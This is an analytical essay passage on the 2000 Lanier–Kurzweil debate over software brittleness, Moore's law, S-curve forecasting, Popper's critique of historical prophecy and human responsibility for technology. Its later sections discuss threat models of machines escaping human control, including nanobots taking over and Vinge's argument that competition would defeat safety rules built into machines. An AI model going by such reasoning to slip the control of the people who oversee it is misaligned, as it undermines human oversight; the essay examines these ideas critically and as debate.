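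Kurzweil replied that some complex software rarely fails, citing the programs that land aircraft and those that monitor patients in intensive care. He knew of no crash caused by automatic landing software, whereas human pilots have caused crashes. These examples refute the idea that all complex software is brittle. But Lanier had written that it was essentially impossible to get computers to perform complex tasks "in a reliable but modifiable way", and that people could only come close at great expense. A landing system does one well-defined job, and its makers can test it on many real landings before relying on it.

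Parnas would probably have accepted the landing example. He objected to the missile-defence software because nobody could test it under realistic conditions, and because it would have to work in a war too short for anyone to repair it. He described ordinary programming as a trial-and-error craft, in which companies release a program once they are finding new errors slowly enough to satisfy management, and users learn to avoid the errors that remain. His essays therefore give Lanier only limited support. A thinking machine would not have to work perfectly the first time, because its builders could test it, repair it and tolerate some mistakes. The brittleness of software is a good reason to expect such a machine later than 2020, but it does not show that nobody can build one.

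George Dyson thought that unreliable components could form a reliable whole. In the passage that McCarty forwarded, Dyson recalled a time when programmers could debug their programs but could not trust the hardware from one moment to the next. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, worked out how to build a dependable machine from parts that sometimes fail. One of his methods replaced each wire with a bundle carrying the same signal and accepted the value on which nearly all the wires agreed. According to Leverentz and Thomas (2018), in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*, enough redundancy can drive the probability of error to zero. Dyson concluded that reliable code on bad hardware and bad code on reliable hardware give the "same results".

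The redundancy that makes hardware reliable does not protect against mistakes in software. Suppose an engineer installs three copies of a part and takes a majority vote. If each copy fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the vote goes wrong with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. When each part fails once in 100 uses, the vote fails about three times in 10,000, less than a thirtieth as often as a single part. But three copies of the same program contain the same mistake and fail on the same input, so the vote cannot correct it. Parnas had already written that he had seen software survive the failure of its components only where, among other things, the failures were unlikely and statistically independent.

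Redundancy also needs fairly good parts to begin with. Lyons warned in a 1962 paper on triple redundancy that it can do harm if the basic system is unreliable. If each copy is wrong 60 per cent of the time, the majority of three is wrong about 65 per cent of the time. According to the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, von Neumann was unhappy with his result because he had to assume better neurons than he could expect in a real brain. Dyson's hope that programmers would learn fault tolerance from living cells also implies that the programs of 2000 were brittle. Cells are not always fault-tolerant either, as Eric Raymond later objected in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Lanier* (2006), citing the effects of single mutations in the genes that lay out a fruit fly's body.

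### Old code and hurried programmers

Lanier thought that brittleness got worse as programs grew. Large programs tend to contain a lot of legacy code, which programmers keep because too much other code depends on it. Pieces written at different times for different purposes clash in small ways, and somebody has to find and fix each clash. Lanier had hated the operating system Unix in the 1970s and was dismayed that investors were celebrating it in 2000 under the name Linux. Linux was actually a new program modelled on Unix, which supports his case because the old design persisted even in newly written code.

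Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina (not the Rodney Brooks who answered Lanier on Edge), had explained in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) why large programs are so hard to build. A builder can repeat the same window a hundred times, but a programmer who notices two similar pieces of code combines them into one. Brooks argued that a larger program therefore has more *different* parts, and that its complexity grows much faster than its size. Ten parts can form 45 pairs that might interfere with each other, while a hundred can form 4,950. Software also has to fit the arbitrary requirements of other systems and institutions, and Brooks saw no way to remove that complexity by redesigning the software alone.

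Lanier blamed Moore's law for making these problems worse. Writing code that future programmers can easily change takes time and money, but faster processors encourage companies to release new versions quickly. Programmers therefore take shortcuts that leave their successors with more brittle code. Lanier thought many of these pressures were systemic and might arise even if non-human agents wrote the code.

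He also described a "reverse Moore's Law", under which programs become slower and more bloated as processors become faster and memory cheaper. Niklaus Wirth, who designed the programming language Pascal, had made the same complaint in *A plea for lean software* (1995), writing that software had grown fat largely because better hardware made this possible. SICPers' *Episode 56* recounts his frustration that a text editor from the 1970s took up about 8 kilobytes while one from the 1990s took up 800 and could do no more. Wirth also passed on a rule that he credited to Martin Reiser: "Software is getting slower more rapidly than hardware becomes faster."

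Wirth thought software bloat was avoidable. He presented his Oberon system as proof that programmers could use a fraction of the usual memory and processing power without giving up flexibility or function. If he was right, better programming habits could prevent much of the bloat, and Lanier had found a fault in the software industry rather than a limit on what computers can do.

Lanier had written that computers took longer to respond to a keypress than they had fifteen years earlier. Kurzweil thought he was romanticising old machines, and invited him to try getting some work done on a computer of that age. He argued that delays persisted because users kept asking for programs that did more, and that faster chips would soon remove the delays if users were content with the functions they had. Neither man offered measurements, though other people later made some. They could both have been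 right, since a program can do far more than its predecessor and still take longer to display a letter. Lanier admitted that he was being a little unfair, because speech recognition and translation had improved and people were learning to run larger databases and networks.

Kurzweil also doubted that lock-in could hold technology back for long. He asked why, if a complicated support system caused lock-in, it had not stopped the internet from expanding. But the internet expanded on communication rules that engineers had settled around 1980. Its growth shows that people can build a great deal on an old design, but not that they can replace it.

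### The file-indexing example

Lanier used his own laptop to explain how a faster computer can seem slower. Around 1990, he had a program that took about an hour to index all his files so that he could search them by content. By 2000 he had a much faster laptop with much more storage, but the program had to run overnight.

Lanier gave no growth rates, but illustrative ones can show how this happens. Suppose that the amount of data doubles every year and the speed of the computer every eighteen months. After ten years there is 1,024 times as much data, on a machine about 100 times as fast. If indexing twice as much data takes twice as many steps, the new time is

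1 hour × 1,024 ÷ 100 ≈ 10 hours.

Many programs have a steeper cost than this. Putting *n* items in order by a good general method takes roughly *n* × log₂ *n* steps. Comparing every item with every other takes roughly *n*² steps, which computer scientists call a quadratic cost. If the laptop held about a million items in 1990 and a billion in 2000, the same hour of work would grow as follows:

| Cost of the method | Growth in the number of steps | Time needed in 2000 |
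|---|---|---|
| Linear (*n*) | 1,024 times | about 10 hours |
| Sorting (*n* × log₂ *n*) | 1,536 times | about 15 hours |
| Quadratic (*n*²) | about 1 million times | about 14 months |

Nobody would sell an indexing program that took fourteen months, but the figure illustrates Lanier's remark that the computation required by plenty of problems rises even more steeply than Moore's law. The work grows much faster still for a program that tries every combination of a set of yes-or-no choices, because each extra choice doubles it. Thirty years of progress at the usual rate made computers a million times as fast, which would let the program handle only twenty more choices in the same time.

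Lanier blamed the slow indexing mainly on parts of the computer improving at different rates. Hard disks had grown in size faster than the connections to them had grown in speed, and he compared the resulting bottleneck to gridlock on a badly designed road. Figures from the time support this. According to Candea's summary of *Rules of Thumb in Data Engineering*, a paper that Jim Gray and Prashant Shenoy presented in February 2000, storage capacity grew 100 times in a decade while the rate at which storage devices could deliver data grew only 10 times. A program that took an hour to read a full disk would therefore take ten hours a decade later, however fast the processor was.

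The example is sound, but it weakens the forecasts less than Lanier supposed. The slower program was indexing vastly more data, and a programmer could save most of the time by indexing only the files that had changed since the night before. More importantly, Kurzweil and Moravec were predicting when computers could imitate the human brain, which was not growing the way hard disks were. The number of steps needed to imitate one brain is therefore fixed, and hardware that keeps doubling in speed will eventually be fast enough to perform them. If that number is large enough, though, this could still take a very long time.

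Kurzweil had reason to think that less computation was needed, because the brain works in real time although its connections are at least ten million times slower than the electronic circuits of 2001. If thinking is computation, as he believed, there must be a way to do it in a manageable number of steps, provided many of them happen at once. The brain is good evidence that such a method exists, but Lanier doubted that anybody knew how to write it as a program.

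### Fast layers and slow layers

Some of Lanier's colleagues hoped that one good program might escape these difficulties. They imagined a neural network running on an ordinary operating system such as Linux. The network would grow larger and faster with Moore's law until it had a moment of insight and rewrote the operating system.

Lanier replied that computers and living things both consist of layers. An operating system changes slowly, which lets the programs that run on it change more quickly. But in every example he knew, a layer that could change fast could not change very much. Germs soon become resistant to a new antibiotic but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. A programmer in 2000 could quickly write a Java applet, a small program that ran inside a web page, but it would look much like every other quickly written applet.

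Lanier admitted that he was breaking his own rule here by thinking like a cybernetic totalist. If species are programs, he suggested, then nature has a software crisis too. He argued that evolution produced sex but has always been very slow, perhaps because new designs that work take so long to find. Kurzweil answered with his law of accelerating returns. The main body plans of animals took tens of millions of years to appear, *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands, and the World Wide Web took only a few years. But *Homo sapiens* differed far less from its ancestors than a new body plan did, so this faster step was also a smaller one, as Lanier's trade-off would predict. The web is a different case from both because people designed it.

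Lanier's own essay contains a better counterexample. He mentioned nature and nurture in the human mind as another pair of slow and fast layers, yet human culture has gone from stone tools to spacecraft while human genes have changed relatively little. A fast layer can evidently change enormously when people store what they learn and build on it. Germs and applets had no comparable way to accumulate knowledge, so they are poor guides to a program that might have one. Lanier wrote only that the pattern "might be an inherent trade-off", and two or three examples do not justify a stronger claim.

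### How quickly programming was improving

Lanier asked whether software was unwieldy only because of human error or because of its nature. He wrote that if the forecasts had any credibility, this was the most important question about the future of mankind. Wirth's experience with Oberon suggested human error. Parnas and Frederick Brooks thought much of the difficulty would remain however well people worked.

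Brooks divided the work of programming in two. The essential part is to decide exactly what a program should do and how its pieces fit together, and to test that design. The accidental part is to express the design in a programming language and get it to run on a particular machine. Most of the great improvements had made the accidental part easier. High-level languages, which spare programmers from writing the machine's own instructions, had raised productivity at least fivefold by most estimates, but the biggest gain came from the first switch to them. If a fraction *a* of the work is accidental, removing it multiplies a programmer's output by 1/(1 − *a*). Removing half the work doubles the output, and a tenfold gain requires removing nine-tenths.

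Brooks doubted that nine-tenths of the work was still accidental. He predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade, though he expected sustained effort on many smaller ones to add up to such a gain. He also thought the anomaly was hardware's fast progress rather than software's slow progress, because no other technology in the history of civilisation had improved a millionfold in price-performance in thirty years.

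Kurzweil accepted that software was improving more slowly than hardware, but maintained that it too was improving exponentially. After forty years of writing programs, he estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power a dollar bought doubled about every year. As evidence, he said that his teams of three or four people achieved in a few months what might have taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years earlier.

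The two statements roughly agree. Twelve people working for twelve months put in 144 person-months. If "a few months" means three or four, the smaller team puts in between 9 and 16, so productivity has risen between 9 and 16 times. Doubling every six years for 25 years would multiply productivity by 2^(25/6), or about 18. His account of the teams implies a doubling time of between six and eight years, and the "or more" in his description of the old teams could explain the gap between 16 and 18. The account is one man's recollection of his own projects, with no check on whether the old and new projects were equally difficult.

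Even if the estimate is right, it supports Lanier's claim that software lagged behind hardware. Over the 25 years in which programmers became 18 times as productive, hardware that doubled every eighteen months would have improved by a factor of about 100,000. Kurzweil's rate is slightly more than a threefold gain per decade, well below the tenfold gain that Brooks had ruled out from any single invention. It also measures how much programmers produced, whereas Lanier was complaining about how well the software worked.

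Kurzweil's more vivid example was speech recognition. In 1985, a $5,000 program had a vocabulary of 1,000 words, needed three hours of training and could not handle continuous speech. By 2001, a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training and could handle continuous speech. Faster chips and a larger market presumably contributed to this improvement along with better programming, and Kurzweil did not separate their effects. Still, his example shows that some kinds of software get much better as hardware improves, contrary to what Lanier's talk of a reverse Moore's law would suggest.

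Kurzweil also corrected the timetable that Lanier had attributed to him. He expected $1,000 of hardware to match the brain by 2020, but thought the software would take until about 2030. If programmers' productivity doubled every six years, it would be about 28 times as high by then. Whether that was enough was unclear, since nobody knew how much work it would take to program a mind. Kurzweil's forecast relied on people not having to program one in the ordinary way.

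### Ways around ordinary programming

Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law was steep enough to outrun the problems of software "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", so he allowed that a major new idea might change this. Cave reported a stronger view, that code could not keep up with processing power "and it never will". Lanier came close to this elsewhere in the essay, when he wrote that computers would not become brilliant engineers if the last fifty years of software were a guide to the next fifty. This argument extrapolates from a past trend, which he went on to criticise Kurzweil for doing.

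In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, Lanier (2000) did not expect the missing ideas to arrive on schedule, because he thought science advanced in bursts. Physics had one around 1900 and had not had another since, while biology was in the middle of one. Computers were getting bigger and faster, but that did not mean computer science was improving exponentially too. This is a reason to distrust any predicted date for a breakthrough, including a very late one.

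Kurzweil denied that his plan depended on anything unforeseen. He wanted to use self-organising methods, in which designers set up a process and let the system work out its own detailed behaviour. His examples were neural networks; Markov models, which use the probabilities of one thing following another; and genetic algorithms, which repeatedly vary candidate solutions and keep the best. He argued that such a system could become more complex without becoming as brittle as a program made of explicit logical rules.

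Kurzweil supported this with an estimate of the information in the human genome. Without its repetitions, the genome contained about 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word, yet it gave rise to a brain with 100 trillion connections. The genome specifies how to grow a brain, with a good deal of randomness, and experience then adjusts the connections. This is a strong argument against the assumption that a mind would need an impossibly long hand-written program, but it does not show that anybody can find the short one. A genome also works only inside a living cell, and the 23 million bytes do not include the cell's machinery.

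Parnas and Frederick Brooks had both doubted that artificial intelligence would rescue programming, but they were thinking mostly of techniques other than Kurzweil's. Parnas particularly distrusted programs built from experts' rules of thumb. The rules turned out to be inconsistent and incomplete, and programmers kept adding more to handle missed cases. Kurzweil did not expect to build a mind that way either. But Parnas also disliked these programs because nobody could predict when they would fail, and Kurzweil wrote that the designers of self-organising systems often could not predict their behaviour. His methods promised programs that were less brittle but harder to understand. This trade-off became much more important than either man's examples suggested when machine learning later succeeded.

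Kurzweil's other source of methods was the brain. He cited Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing and turned the models into software. According to Kurzweil, the software matched the results of subtle experiments on human hearing. When Watts used it to prepare sound for a speech recogniser, the system could pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil expected detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. Watts's models were a start, but they all covered one sense, so their success was weak evidence that the regions people use for planning or reasoning could be modelled too.

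He attributed such doubts to "engineer's pessimism", the habit of judging a whole field by the difficulty of one's current task. In 1985, he recalled, biochemists who had just spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of the genome did not believe that anyone could read all of it in fifteen years. Yet if the amount they read doubled each year, they would finish during the fourteenth year. But those biochemists knew what they had to read and could count how much remained, whereas nobody could measure how much of the software for intelligence was finished.

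Fabulich conceded more to Lanier than Kurzweil did, agreeing that the fifth belief would stay false until computers contained human-level minds. Lanier's argument then becomes one about reaching that threshold, since human programmers would have to produce the first such mind with the poor tools they already had. After that, Brooks's distinction between essential and accidental work would no longer support his conclusion, because machines could do both.

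Progress beyond the threshold could still be slow. A million machine programmers would have to make their code fit together, and Lanier had suggested that the pressures on human programmers might affect non-human ones too. Fabulich conceded that making intelligence better, rather than just faster, might be fundamentally hard. In that case, he wrote, the singularity would not come soon, and only historians looking back would notice how much had changed.

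### Superb hardware and mediocre software

Lanier thought that if hardware kept following Moore's law for another twenty or thirty years and software did not improve, looking after computers would occupy almost everyone alive. He called this "a planet of helpdesks" and said it would fulfil the socialist dream of full employment by capitalist means. In his postscript, he suggested that it might already have begun, under the name of the knowledge economy.

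This forecast was exaggerated even by the standards of 2000. Brooks had counted a millionfold improvement in hardware in the thirty years before 1986, yet most people had not ended up maintaining computers for a living. Lanier gave no reason to expect the next millionfold improvement to have such a different effect.

Lanier expected the same trouble in medicine. Biotechnology companies were building useful databases and models, but each worked in its own way, and tired researchers had to move data between them. Even if scientists could change a person's DNA however they liked, designing and thoroughly checking a particular change would remain immensely difficult. He therefore expected that only the rich would be able to afford very long lives.

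Kurzweil replied that information technologies quickly become almost free, as the web had shown. He assumed the continuing progress that Lanier disputed, but Lanier's forecast is doubtful even without that assumption, because software is expensive to write and very cheap to copy. A treatment could depend on the most difficult program ever written and still be affordable if millions of patients shared the cost. Lanier's conclusion would follow only if each patient needed a great deal of new programming or constant technical support.

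Lanier saw one benefit in bad software. He reasoned that if computers made long life cheap, they would also do so for the biological weapons that Joy feared. He thought the world could absorb long life if it were expensive, because few people would have it. He concluded that the features of computers that drive people crazy were "the best insurance our species has for long term survival". He also joked that a Windows crash would probably save humanity from a race of superintelligent robots, who would be left begging people to reboot them.

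Faulty software would not protect against the two dangers equally. A doctor has to make a treatment safe for every patient, which is very hard with faulty software. Someone who wants to start an epidemic can ignore side effects and failed attempts, and needs only one version that spreads.

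## From rising curves to inevitability, and from inevitability to lost responsibility

Lanier also doubted the forecasts because he did not believe that a rising curve shows where history is going, an objection that would hold even if software kept up with hardware. He set this out in his postscript of 20 November 2000, after he and Kurzweil had spoken at the same event in Atlanta. Kurzweil had shown slides of exponential growth and labelled them a "countdown" to the singularity.

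### Chosen points and bounded curves

Lanier suspected that Kurzweil had picked points to fit the curves he wanted. One of Kurzweil's slides extended Moore's law back to mechanical calculators. Another began with the Cambrian explosion, when many of the main groups of animals appeared, and ended with modern technology, as if these were the same kind of thing. Lanier pointed out that a pessimist could line up Sputnik, the Apollo programme, the space shuttle and the recent failures of Mars probes, and conclude that space exploration was winding down. He had heard opponents of NASA's budget argue this way, and thought their extrapolation as meaningless as Kurzweil's.

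Kurzweil replied that the pattern became clearer with every machine he added. He asked whether Lanier really thought a calculating device from 1901 offered better value than the computers of 2001. This is a good answer for computing, where speed per dollar can be measured and a sceptic can check more machines. It does not work for the history of life, because somebody has to decide which events count as milestones. People also know more about recent changes than distant ones, so a list of milestones tends to cluster near the present even if change came at a steady rate.

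Even the chip makers' own graph involved some selection. Mollick (2006) found that Gordon Moore's 1975 graph of chip complexity included no chips from 1965 to 1968. Moore later explained that he wanted to plot the limit of what manufacturers could make, and hardly any products from those years came close to it. His business partner Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in two popular articles in 1977 without this qualification, so it seemed to show almost twenty years of uninterrupted growth. Mollick concluded that the missing chips would have made the line much less regular. The growth was real but less steady than it looked, which weakens predictions that use the curve to set a date.

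Lanier accepted that many exponential trends are real, but argued mainly that they are local and come to an end. Dinosaurs probably grew in an arms race, each species becoming larger because the others did. He imagined a "Kurzweilosaurus" predicting that its descendants would soon be able to touch the moon, and soon after that be as big as the universe. Kurzweil thought the comparison irrelevant, since a larger body may or may not help an animal, while more computing power for the same money always helps its owner. That is a good reason to expect people to keep trying to improve computers, but a weaker reason to expect them to succeed. People would also welcome airliners that were twice as fast for the same fare, but that demand has not produced them.

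Lanier's most useful example was a forecast that he attributed to *Time* magazine in 1966. It predicted that by 2000 nobody in America would work for a living, and every citizen would receive a stipend of $30,000 to $40,000 in 1966 dollars. Productivity kept growing exponentially, as the magazine had assumed, but people still worked for a living. Lanier suggested reasons including population growth, rising inequality, and laws and habits built around the work ethic. Kurzweil objected that one mistaken forecast does not discredit all discussion of trends. He was right, but the example still shows that a trend can continue without producing the predicted result. In the same way, computing power could keep doubling without producing a mind.

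Lanier's last example came from his childhood. Someone could have plotted the American Revolution, the Civil War, women's suffrage, the civil rights struggle and the movements of the 1960s on a graph, and seen the circle of empathy widening faster and faster. The process seemed headed for a singularity in about 1969, when he was nine, and he recalled how depressed people were when it failed to arrive. Nobody drew such a graph at the time, and Lanier was describing a mood he remembered. He admitted that he still wanted to believe in moral progress, the one large, smooth curve he made an exception for.

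Kurzweil's "countdown" also needed a date, which an exponential curve alone cannot provide. A quantity that doubles every year never becomes infinite, and its graph looks the same at every stage apart from the scale. Kurzweil based the date on his estimates of the brain's computing power and of the time needed to write the software.

### Successive S-curves

Kurzweil agreed that every particular technology reaches a limit. He described its progress as an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. He argued that the limit encourages engineers to look for a replacement, which starts a new S-curve above the old one, and that a series of these curves adds up to continuing exponential growth. For example, when engineers could not make vacuum tubes any smaller and keep the vacuum, they turned to transistors.

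As in his book, he counted five such technologies in the twentieth century, but he now left out purely mechanical machines and made relay computers a separate stage. The change hardly affects the curve, but it shows that the number of stages is partly a matter of judgment. He expected flat integrated circuits to reach their limit in ten to fifteen years and three-dimensional circuits to replace them. Dozens of projects were already developing three-dimensional circuits, and several had small working systems.

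Five technologies give only four changes from one to the next, a small sample. It is also biased, since computing attracted attention because its replacements had kept arriving. Kurzweil acknowledged that transport, by contrast, had levelled off at the top of its S-curve, and explained that people had less need to travel now that they could communicate so easily. This is doubtful, since people were travelling more than ever. If he was right, though, a replacement arrives only where people still want one badly enough, so the cascade depends on demand as well as ingenuity.

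Early data cannot show whether a curve is going to level off. Let *e* be the value that a pure exponential would have reached and *K* the ceiling. The simplest S-curve, the logistic curve, then has the value

*s* = *e* ÷ (1 + *e*/*K*), which gives *s*/*e* = 1 − *s*/*K*.

The S-curve therefore falls short of the exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling that it has reached. At 5 per cent of the ceiling, it is only 5 per cent below. With an initial doubling time of eighteen months, the two then separate as follows:

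| S-curve, as a share of the ceiling | Exponential, as a share of the ceiling | Years after the 5 per cent mark |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% | 0 |
| 20% | 25% | 3.4 |
| 50% | 100% | 6.4 |
| 90% | 900% | 11.1 |

Real measurements are too scattered to reveal a gap of 5 per cent. Mollick plotted the density of 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found a doubling time of about 26 months, but the fitted curve explained only 76 per cent of the variation. An observer at the 5 per cent mark would see what looked like exponential growth, but its rate would fall to half the original within six and a half years.

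This uncertainty affects Lanier as much as Kurzweil, because the same data are equally consistent with a ceiling a thousand times higher. Finding the ceiling requires studying the technology itself, such as how small a transistor can be, how much heat a chip can lose, and whether a proposed replacement works. Kurzweil's working three-dimensional circuits were therefore better evidence for his forecast than another slide showing a rising curve.

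Kurzweil also corrected Lanier's date for the singularity itself. Lanier had written that it would come about a quarter of the way into the century, and elsewhere that a "criticality" might arrive in about 2020. Kurzweil, who defined the singularity for this purpose as the time when nonbiological intelligence dominates biological intelligence, expected it in perhaps 2040 or 2050, a decade or two after he expected the software to be ready. Lanier had thus made the forecast sound more urgent by placing the event 15 to 30 years earlier than Kurzweil did. The correction does not answer Lanier's objection to extrapolating, and a later date leaves more time for the trends to depart from the forecast.

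### Popper on trends and prophecy

Lanier wrote that cybernetic totalism shared "a doctrine of historical predestination" with some of history's worst ideologies. The philosopher Karl Popper had made a similar complaint about Marxism long before, though Lanier did not mention him. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that nobody can scientifically predict the future course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can scientifically predict what people will only discover later. He also distinguished laws of nature, which hold everywhere, from trends, which last only as long as the conditions behind them. He accused prophets of failing to imagine how those conditions might change.

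Popper's argument is stronger against some forecasts than others. Kurzweil could predict that there would be a sixth technology without knowing how it would work, just as an insurer can predict the number of house fires without knowing which houses will burn. But an insurer has records of many thousands of houses to work from, whereas Kurzweil had only four changes of technology. Vinge came closer to meeting Popper's standard. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly different version of the essay discussed earlier, described the symptoms people should expect to see if the singularity was not going to happen.

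Lanier's conclusion echoes two further points from Popper. The first is that a prediction can influence the event it predicts. Popper called this the "Oedipus effect", after the king whose father fulfilled a prophecy by trying to escape it. The second, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), is a warning that belief in historical destiny relieves people of responsibility, because they may stop resisting what they think will happen anyway.

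### Three claims about responsibility

Lanier agreed with his opponents that technology would soon bring huge and sudden changes, but he believed that individual people who did specific things would be responsible for whatever happened. He called treating technology as autonomous "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy". He was making three claims that each need a different kind of support: a factual claim that machines will stay dependent on people, a moral claim that people are responsible for what happens, and a causal claim that belief in autonomous technology helps to bring it about.

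On the factual claim, Lanier considered the fear that nanobots, or microscopic robots, would take over. He thought there were three likely cases: they might run old software such as Linux, they might evolve as slowly as natural organisms and do little for millions of years, or they might soon do new things but depend on humans. He concluded that humans would be in control in all three.

The list leaves out the case that frightened Joy, in which machines soon do new things without depending on anyone. Lanier considered this unlikely because of his argument about software, so the factual claim is only as strong as that argument. His other cases are also less safe than he supposed. A robot could cause a disaster with its old software if that software was good at making copies. Natural organisms can do great harm in far less than millions of years, as Lanier's own example of germs becoming resistant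 to antibiotics shows. And people do not always control a machine that depends on them, since a city could not safely switch off its electricity grid even though the grid needs engineers to run.

Lanier's moral claim that people are responsible for the machines they build would hold even if those machines were fully independent. If a laboratory releases a germ, the germ spreads without further help, and the people who released it are still to blame. But Lanier went too far when he wrote, "There is no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility." Abdication is something people do, and they can do it whatever the machine is capable of. A bank manager who refuses a loan because of a program's output has abdicated responsibility to a program with no autonomy.

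The moral claim has a different weakness, because few large technologies result from one person doing one specific thing. Thousands of engineers, investors and customers each contribute a little, and most of them could leave without changing the result. Kurzweil thought Lanier would agree that "our destiny is in our hands", but he regarded our technology as part of those hands. If machines share in the decisions, it is even harder to know whom to hold to account.

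The factual and causal claims seem to conflict. If machines will always depend on people, belief cannot make them autonomous, and the prophecy cannot fulfil itself. The conflict disappears if Lanier meant that people who believe machines are autonomous will start to obey them. A government that leaves its decisions to a program has put the program in charge, even if the program is stupid. This reading fits his examples of credit ratings and bad software, and it does not require anyone to build a thinking machine. But it only concerns how people behave. To support the larger idea that belief can drive a technology forward, Lanier needed an example, and the best documented one was Moore's law.

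### Moore's law as an industry target

In *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie objected to the idea that technologies follow a "natural trajectory". He thought the phrase makes a technology sound like a thrown stone, which physical forces carry along once a person has set it in motion. He argued that a persistent pattern of technological change has momentum, but never of its own, and that it persists partly because engineers and others believe it will.

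MacKenzie's best evidence came from supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the field broadly agreed on how fast the machines were likely to improve, for example tenfold every five years. The designer of the ETA10 told MacKenzie that he had used this forecast to set his target, a machine ten times as fast as its predecessor. A chip expert told the designer to expect chips about four times as fast, so he used several processors at once to gain the remaining factor of 2.5.

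The same belief also held designers back. A more ambitious machine would have cost more and been more likely to fail, so they aimed for the speed everyone expected instead of the highest speed they could imagine. This suggests that a shared forecast can make progress more regular without making it faster. The smoothness that Kurzweil took as evidence of an underlying law may have come partly from designers using the same estimate.

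MacKenzie complained that hardly anyone had published research on what caused Moore's law. Historians later took up the question. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, Rice University historian Cyrus Mody explained why the industry needed a common target. Making a chip takes many interdependent steps, and different companies supply the tools and materials for each. A firm that changes one step needs the other firms to be ready at the same time, often years later. Moore's law gave them all a date to work towards, and the industry wrote it into an official plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, with targets for almost every part of the process.

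Mody observed that producers and consumers all help to maintain Moore's law, yet feel subject to it. Even a chief executive feels locked in, because competitors and suppliers seem to be locked in too. Lanier feared something very similar, that people would experience their own arrangements as a force of nature. Mody contrasted this view with Kevin Kelly's. Kelly, who had also replied to Lanier on Edge, thought the law was inherent in the materials, so people could do little to speed it up and perhaps not much to slow it down.

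Historians disagree about how early the law began to shape the industry. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Moore designed the law as a tool for driving innovation, selling chips and beating competitors, and that he and his closest associates later set up the national and international roadmaps. These were certainly specific actions by individual people. But Moore told Mollick that he doubted whether anyone had planned a business around his 1975 forecast, or had even paid attention to it. He was recalling events from thirty years earlier, and may have been modest. By 2015, he was willing to say that the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", in a remark van Gerven quotes in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*.

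If Moore's recollection is accurate, the trend is older than the widespread belief in it, and something else must have kept it going at first. Mollick argues that in the early 1980s this was international competition. American companies tried to use their 64-kilobit memory chips to prepare for the following generation and ran into unexpected problems. Japanese companies improved their previous designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. In the past, the American delay would have postponed the whole generation of chips, but this time Japanese companies took the market. Companies learned that they had to keep roughly the same pace as their rivals.

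The causal claim is therefore partly true of Moore's law. Belief in the law coordinated the work and made progress more regular, but profit and competition also drove it, and it depended on what was physically possible with the materials. MacKenzie denied that all prophecies fulfil themselves, and noted that many widely held predictions about technology turn out to be false. Chip engineers also usually had a fair idea of what to try next, so a roadmap could help many companies have the next step ready at the same time. A roadmap could not do the same for a thinking machine in 2000, because nobody knew what steps led to one.

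Moore's law also differs from what worried Lanier in that nearly everyone in the industry wanted it to continue. MacKenzie's example of nuclear missiles is closer to his concern. Some people thought more accurate missiles were dangerous because they might tempt a country to destroy its opponent's weapons in a first strike. Yet these people often did not oppose the missiles, because they assumed that greater accuracy was inevitable and that no arms-control agreement could stop it. MacKenzie thought their silence helped make it possible. The belief in inevitability discouraged opponents, as Popper and Lanier had warned.

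### When nobody can stop it alone

Vinge's argument from competition did not rely on any curve. He wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, because each advance in automation brings such a large advantage that banning it only ensures somebody else gets it first. He thought competition would also defeat safety rules built into the machines, because any rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals.

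Vinge's account poses a serious difficulty for Lanier because people make every decision in it, and none of them believes that technology acts by itself. Each competitor may prefer that nobody build the machine, yet still build it out of fear that the others will. Correcting their philosophy would not help, since their reasoning is sound given what they expect the others to do.

An outcome can be nearly unavoidable even when every individual can refuse. Suppose 50 organisations can build a dangerous machine, and each has a 99 per cent chance of refraining in any one year. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them refrain for ten years is 0.99^500, or less than 1 per cent. With only three organisations, it would be 0.99^30, or about 74 per cent. The result depends on how many organisations can build the machine and whether they decide independently. Inspections and treaties,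 which Joy wanted, are attempts to change both.

Mollick's history of memory chips supports Vinge up to a point, since the companies that fell behind lost their market. But between 1976 and 1979 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry brought five electronics companies together in a research programme, and the government paid 40 per cent of its cost, about a quarter of a billion dollars. The competition that American companies experienced as unavoidable resulted partly from a decision by officials who could have spent the money on something else. Vinge treated competition as a permanent feature of human nature, but governments can strengthen or weaken it.

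Even if nobody could prevent the machine, that would not automatically excuse the people who built it. Suppose a firing squad of twelve soldiers shoots an innocent prisoner, and any one of the shots would have killed him. Each soldier can truthfully say that the prisoner would have died anyway. If that were a complete excuse, nobody would be responsible for the death, so what each soldier did still matters. The excuse is stronger for someone who would lose a lot by refusing and achieve nothing, so a junior engineer has a better excuse than the head of a company or a government.

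The claim that somebody else would have done it also usually leaves out that the other person might have done it later or more carefully, or might have stopped if fewer people were racing. Vinge recognised this. Immediately after arguing that the singularity was unavoidable, he wrote that "we are the initiators" and compared humanity to someone about to start an avalanche. He thought people were free to set the initial conditions and make some outcomes more likely than others, although he admitted that it might not be clear which nudge was the right one. On his view, people cannot choose whether the singularity happens, but they still have some responsibility for how it happens.

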